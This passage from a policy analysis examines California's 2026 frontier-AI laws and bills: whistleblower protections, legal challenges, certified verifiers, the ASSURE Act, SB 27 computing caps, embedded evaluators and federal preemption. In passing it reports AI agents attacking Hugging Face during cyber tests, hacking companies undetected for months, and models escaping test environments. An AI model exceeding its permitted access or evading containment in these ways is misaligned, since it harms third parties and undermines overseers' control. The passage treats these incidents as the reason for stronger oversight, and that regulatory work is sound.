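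In the earlier example, suppose protecting whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 2 to 20 percent. Under a 3 percent fine, the average cost of lying would rise from $30 million to $300 million, more than the $50 million gain. Under a $1 million cap, it would rise only from $20,000 to $200,000.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious public danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to their officers and directors,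 except those the report implicates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised information about them.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They usually exclude an engineer on a product team or a contractor hired to attack the company's models. An earlier version of the bill covered employees and contractors of large developers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

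California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. It gives less help to an engineer who sees something dangerous but legal. An OpenAI engineer worried about the agents' behaviour in June might have struggled to name a law the company was breaking, since it is unclear whether even the July attack fell under SB 53's reporting rules. New York's general law is broader, covering many independent contractors and reports of substantial danger to public health or safety.

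Companies can also use contracts to keep people quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away equity that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities or dangers, and stop companies from making them sign away these rights. Congress had not passed it when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Federal law already protects staff at listed companies who report securities fraud, so Anthropic's stock market listing would help protect its employees when they report a safety claim that also misled investors.

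### Free speech, trade secrets and federal law

In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law, separate from SB 53, that requires developers to describe their training data publicly. xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Developers could bring similar claims against SB 53.

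American courts let states require businesses to disclose facts more readily than opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's services if the burden was reasonable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the state was forcing companies to express views on contested questions.

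Keeping the reports confidential may not solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that companies assess in writing how their online services might harm children, even though the assessments went only to the state. In November 2025, while an appeal continued, it temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report climate-related financial risks, but refused to block one requiring them to report greenhouse-gas emissions.

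A model's release date is a fact, but assessing whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe involves judgement, and a developer could compare that assessment to the reports on harm to children. California could reply that the assessment concerns the company's own product and that the company chooses its own thresholds and methods. The ban on false statements is easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. A court could therefore strike down part of the duty to disclose and keep the penalty for false statements.

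Trade secrets get separate protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A company has a much weaker claim if it knows when it submits data that the government may disclose it. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. SB 53 is less vulnerable to a trade-secret challenge than the training-data law because it lets developers redact trade secrets. Allowing redactions also makes a missing disclosure harder to punish, since the attorney general may first have to prove that the missing passage was not a trade secret.

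Federal law could also displace the state rules. The US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its powers to override state AI laws. California's attorney general joined 23 others in objecting, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An agency can override state law only with authority from Congress. If Congress overrode the frontier AI laws, the states would probably keep their general laws against deception, which apply to every business, but they would lose the duties that require developers to publish disclosures.

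## From company reports to mandatory outside inspection, September to December 2026

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all start from documents that developers write about themselves, and only Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor. After the July intrusion, California began to shift the checking to outsiders. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up a profession of AI verifiers, and in November a state report recommended making outside inspection mandatory. On 7 December legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, that would write much of this into law. Neither bill has been enacted, and a draft law in Congress could block parts of them.

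### Certified verifiers and registered auditors

State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, the first of the September laws, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, the second. In June they announced that they were amending the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, technically expert private bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether a system complies with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. A developer might ask a verification organisation whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, and an auditor whether its safety framework covers the ten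 topics that SB 53 requires.

Neither California's scheme nor Illinois's is running yet. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which California Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and the procedure for applying. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, appears to be for the register of auditors. Illinois's compulsory audits begin a month later.

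Using these verifiers appears to be voluntary for developers. The order lists a duty to host verification organisations among possible amendments to existing law, which implies that no such duty exists now. The two laws could still have an effect, because an insurer, a utility or a future legislature can require an assessment by a certified organisation without having to work out who is qualified to give one.

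Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who later advised on California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a stronger version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy a licensed regulator's services. Private regulators could pay staff more than a government department could and change their methods faster.

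The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could switch agencies. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. A government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it needs its own experts to recognise leniency.

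### The September order and the November report

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, notes that the order came two years after Newsom vetoed tougher rules. It cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and people who had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. Newsom asked the agency whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

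- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organisations on site for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

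The agency's report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and shutdown procedures that outsiders have verified. It also proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, though the order had not mentioned either power.

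The September order had raised the possibility of checking developers' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. In its report two months later, the agency instead recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

Newsom defended this by comparing self-regulation to a fox guarding a henhouse and citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments. Those cases show that the companies' own controls failed, but not that a state agency would have written better ones. A stronger reason for common standards is that inspectors need something to measure developers against. Under Illinois's audits, a developer with a lax framework can still pass.

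The case for waiting is that acting early can entrench ineffective policies. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting late leaves people exposed. They describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence first. California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027, so the state would be setting standards before it had published any of that evidence. But the summer's incidents produced a good deal of evidence independently of the law. The state could start with requirements unlikely to become outdated, such as a ban on connecting a test environment to the internet without written approval, and leave the choice of software to the developer.

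### What the ASSURE Act would change

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would amend and rename SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor. Her office writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that one reason for the bill is that nobody could tell whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the bill's lower computing threshold in *RTFB* (2026).

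| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development |
| Models used only by staff | Summary of any risk assessment | Risk assessment required before use |
| Outside inspection | None | Evaluators assigned by the state to large developers |
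| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours; 1 hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Loss of control | Reportable only after death or injury | Covers incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES can issue them |

The lower threshold would cover many more models. A cluster of 30,000 AI chips that takes over three months to reach SB 53's threshold would pass the new one in under ten days. The spending test would cover companies that have billions from investors but no product. These companies have little revenue, so they escape most of SB 53 even if their staff are using a very capable model.

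An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access. Because the state would assign these evaluators, a developer could not pick a lenient one or drop a critical one. To be useful, their right of access would have to cover alerts, logs and the staff who handled them, as well as the models. An evaluator at OpenAI who could read the incident log might have questioned the decision on 27 June to let the cyber tests continue, while one who received only finished risk assessments would have learned nothing until it was too late.

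The duty to assess a model before staff use it would require tests that can themselves be dangerous. In the July case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking the kind of test a developer would run for such an assessment. The law would have to treat testing as a risk too, and require someone to check the test environment before the test begins.

As with the existing deadlines, the effect of a 24-hour deadline depends on when it starts to run. If it had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on the day the company told the public anyway. Very short deadlines also tend to produce reports with little detail, and the federal road-safety agency has dropped its one-day limit for crash reports. California could ask for a brief notice within a day and a full report later.

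Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. These could include suspending a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as SB 53 with "actual enforcement". The power to suspend a model may matter more than the fines. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $27 million for each day of suspension, while the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

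A suspension would also stop customers from using the model. If a hospital or a water company relied on it, a mistaken order could do more harm than the incident it was meant to contain, particularly if the customer had no manual fallback. Cal OES would need to know who used the model and for what, and developers of general-purpose models often don't know this themselves. An order also couldn't recall an open-weight model, although it could stop the developer from releasing a new version.

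### Monthly computing reports under SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, concerns the pace of AI development. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, wants developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes limits that would apply from 1 April 2027 to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. These companies could use only a set share of their computing power for that research, and would have to wait a set period before using a new model to speed it up. The bill does not yet specify the share or the period.

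The limits would depend on the companies' own figures. Independent verification of the reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit them before then. Lifland and colleagues also warn that the bill counts computer operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half of its identical chips for research, at 40 percent of their maximum speed, and the other half to serve customers, at 20 percent. Research then accounts for 50 percent of the operations the chips could have performed, but 67 percent of those they did perform. A company facing a 60 percent cap would choose the first measure to stay under it.

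Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, which the bill also leaves blank, per violation per day. These criticisms come from supporters of the bill. Lifland and colleagues advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, and would like the bill to slow AI development more than it does.

### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as its own employees. After some years, the commission moves them to another plant so that they do not become too close to the staff. Operators' fees cover most of the commission's budget, but the operators do not choose the inspectors or pay them directly. California could copy this arrangement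 by charging developers a levy and paying the evaluators itself. If evaluators had to negotiate their fees with the developer, the developer would keep some of the influence that state assignment was supposed to remove.

Continuous presence has not prevented serious failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout the years this took. The commission already suspected that plants of this type might have cracks in the same area, but it had let the operator delay the shutdown needed to check for them. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced that decision.

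Bank examiners have had similar trouble. Carmen Segarra, who worked inside Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank, and journalists published the recordings in 2014. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

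Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Rotating inspectors and having the state pay them reduces the risk for individual inspectors, but at Davis-Besse the pressure affected the agency's leadership. California is vulnerable to this because frontier developers bring it jobs and tax revenue. One protection would be a rule requiring Cal OES to answer an evaluator's serious warning in writing within a few days, so that ignoring it leaves a record.

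Nuclear inspectors can also rely on the detailed technical limits in each plant's licence. An inspector who finds a pump outside its permitted range does not have to argue about whether this is dangerous. AI evaluators have few agreed limits of this kind, and a developer can nearly always offer an innocent interpretation of a worrying result. This is probably the best argument for California's baseline standards, and it suggests that the state should not expect much from embedded evaluators until those standards are in place.

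### Scarce evaluators, secrets and cost

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported. Far fewer may be willing to leave their jobs and work inside a company for several years. If six large developers each hosted ten evaluators for three-year terms, California would need 60 people at the start and 20 more every year. Auditors for Illinois and evaluators under the EU Code of Practice would have to come from the same pool, and the developers would also be trying to hire the best candidates.

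Measures that protect secrets make the shortage of evaluators worse. If each evaluator could work with only one developer, a restriction the companies have already discussed, the state would need a separate team for each company, and no one could notice a fault that two companies shared. A less restrictive rule would let most evaluators switch developers after a waiting period and limit the most sensitive material, such as model weights, to a few who could not switch.

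Developers may also worry that the state could use secrets they share with evaluators to sue them. Attorney General Bonta, a sponsor of AB 1, is also suing OpenAI. If the state can use what evaluators learn in its next lawsuit, engineers will be careful about what they say in front of them. Legal protection like that given to aviation crash investigators' reports would help, but it would need an exception for deliberate concealment.

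The cost would be trivial for the largest companies. Ten evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is 0.05 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 5 percent of a $100 million one. Critics of AI regulation often argue that such rules help big companies by burdening small ones, which is another meaning of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz replies that both California bills place their meaningful restrictions only on frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is mostly right, but companies just above the $100 million line have the best grounds for complaint. The state could help them by scaling the number of evaluators to the developer's size.

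### False assurance from certificates

A certificate can mislead even when the verifier is competent and honest. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI systems have a dangerous fault, and that verifiers catch 7 of the 10 and wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones. About 85 sound systems and 3 faulty ones pass, so the chance that a certified system is faulty falls from 10 percent to about 3.4 percent. But if a power company trusts the certificate enough to move a system from its help desk to its control room, where a fault would do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is more than three times that of leaving an uncertified system at the help desk.

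The risk is greater if certificates also offer legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Such a defence would attract companies that would not otherwise volunteer for certification. But it would also reward them for finding the most lenient verifier, and reduce an injured person's chance of compensation when the verifier was wrong.

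A more useful certificate would expire when the system changes, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings, and would list the uses it covers and the tests the system failed. The power company could then see that nobody had tested the system for a control room. Verification organisations could also publish how often systems they passed later caused incidents. This would help the state recognise a lenient verifier, though serious failures may be too rare to give useful figures for several years.

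### Support from inside the companies

Several employees of frontier developers have publicly backed the California bills. Mowshowitz cites Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supports both based on what he has heard about them, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, thought AB 1 seemed good but had mixed feelings about the computing limits in SB 27. These are personal opinions and do not commit their employers.

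Senior executives have called for regulation in more general terms. Newsweek quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as writing that governments will need to define a safe frontier for AI development in law in 2027, and that industry standards "aren't enough on their own". A Microsoft white paper recommends that governments evaluate advanced models and set legal limits on the most dangerous abilities. A company can support those aims and still oppose a particular bill. Developers have privately tried to control what outside evaluators publish, which suggests that the details of AB 1 will be more contentious than the principle.

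The bill could also change a great deal before a vote. SB 53 lost its independent audits and most of its maximum fine in the same legislature. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to act quickly on the November recommendations. That promise does not commit him to signing AB 1 as Bauer-Kahan wrote it.

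### The federal alternative

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with listed laws, and called for a proposal for a national law to replace them.

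The order argued that 50 different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade courts or Congress. The second argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs.

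Congress has a clearer power to override the states. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek reports that no one has formally introduced it and that it could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. Requirements for embedded evaluators and for checks before internal use would be most at risk of being blocked, because they apply while a developer is still building and testing its models. If the draft became law on 1 July 2027, the block would last until mid-2030.

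The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is stronger for inspection than for reporting. A company can already send nearly the same incident report to California, New York and Illinois, but if each state placed its own evaluators inside OpenAI, three teams would ask for the same logs and the states would compete for the same few experts. A single federal inspectorate could avoid both problems. It could also examine models that the armed forces use, which would be much harder for state inspectors.

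A national law would have these advantages only if it provided for inspection. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, which would let states add stricter rules. Three House members from both parties published their own outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Congress blocked the state laws and then failed to agree on federal inspectors, developers would check themselves for those three years.

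The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. California's legislature starts its main work on AB 1 and SB 27 the next day, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.
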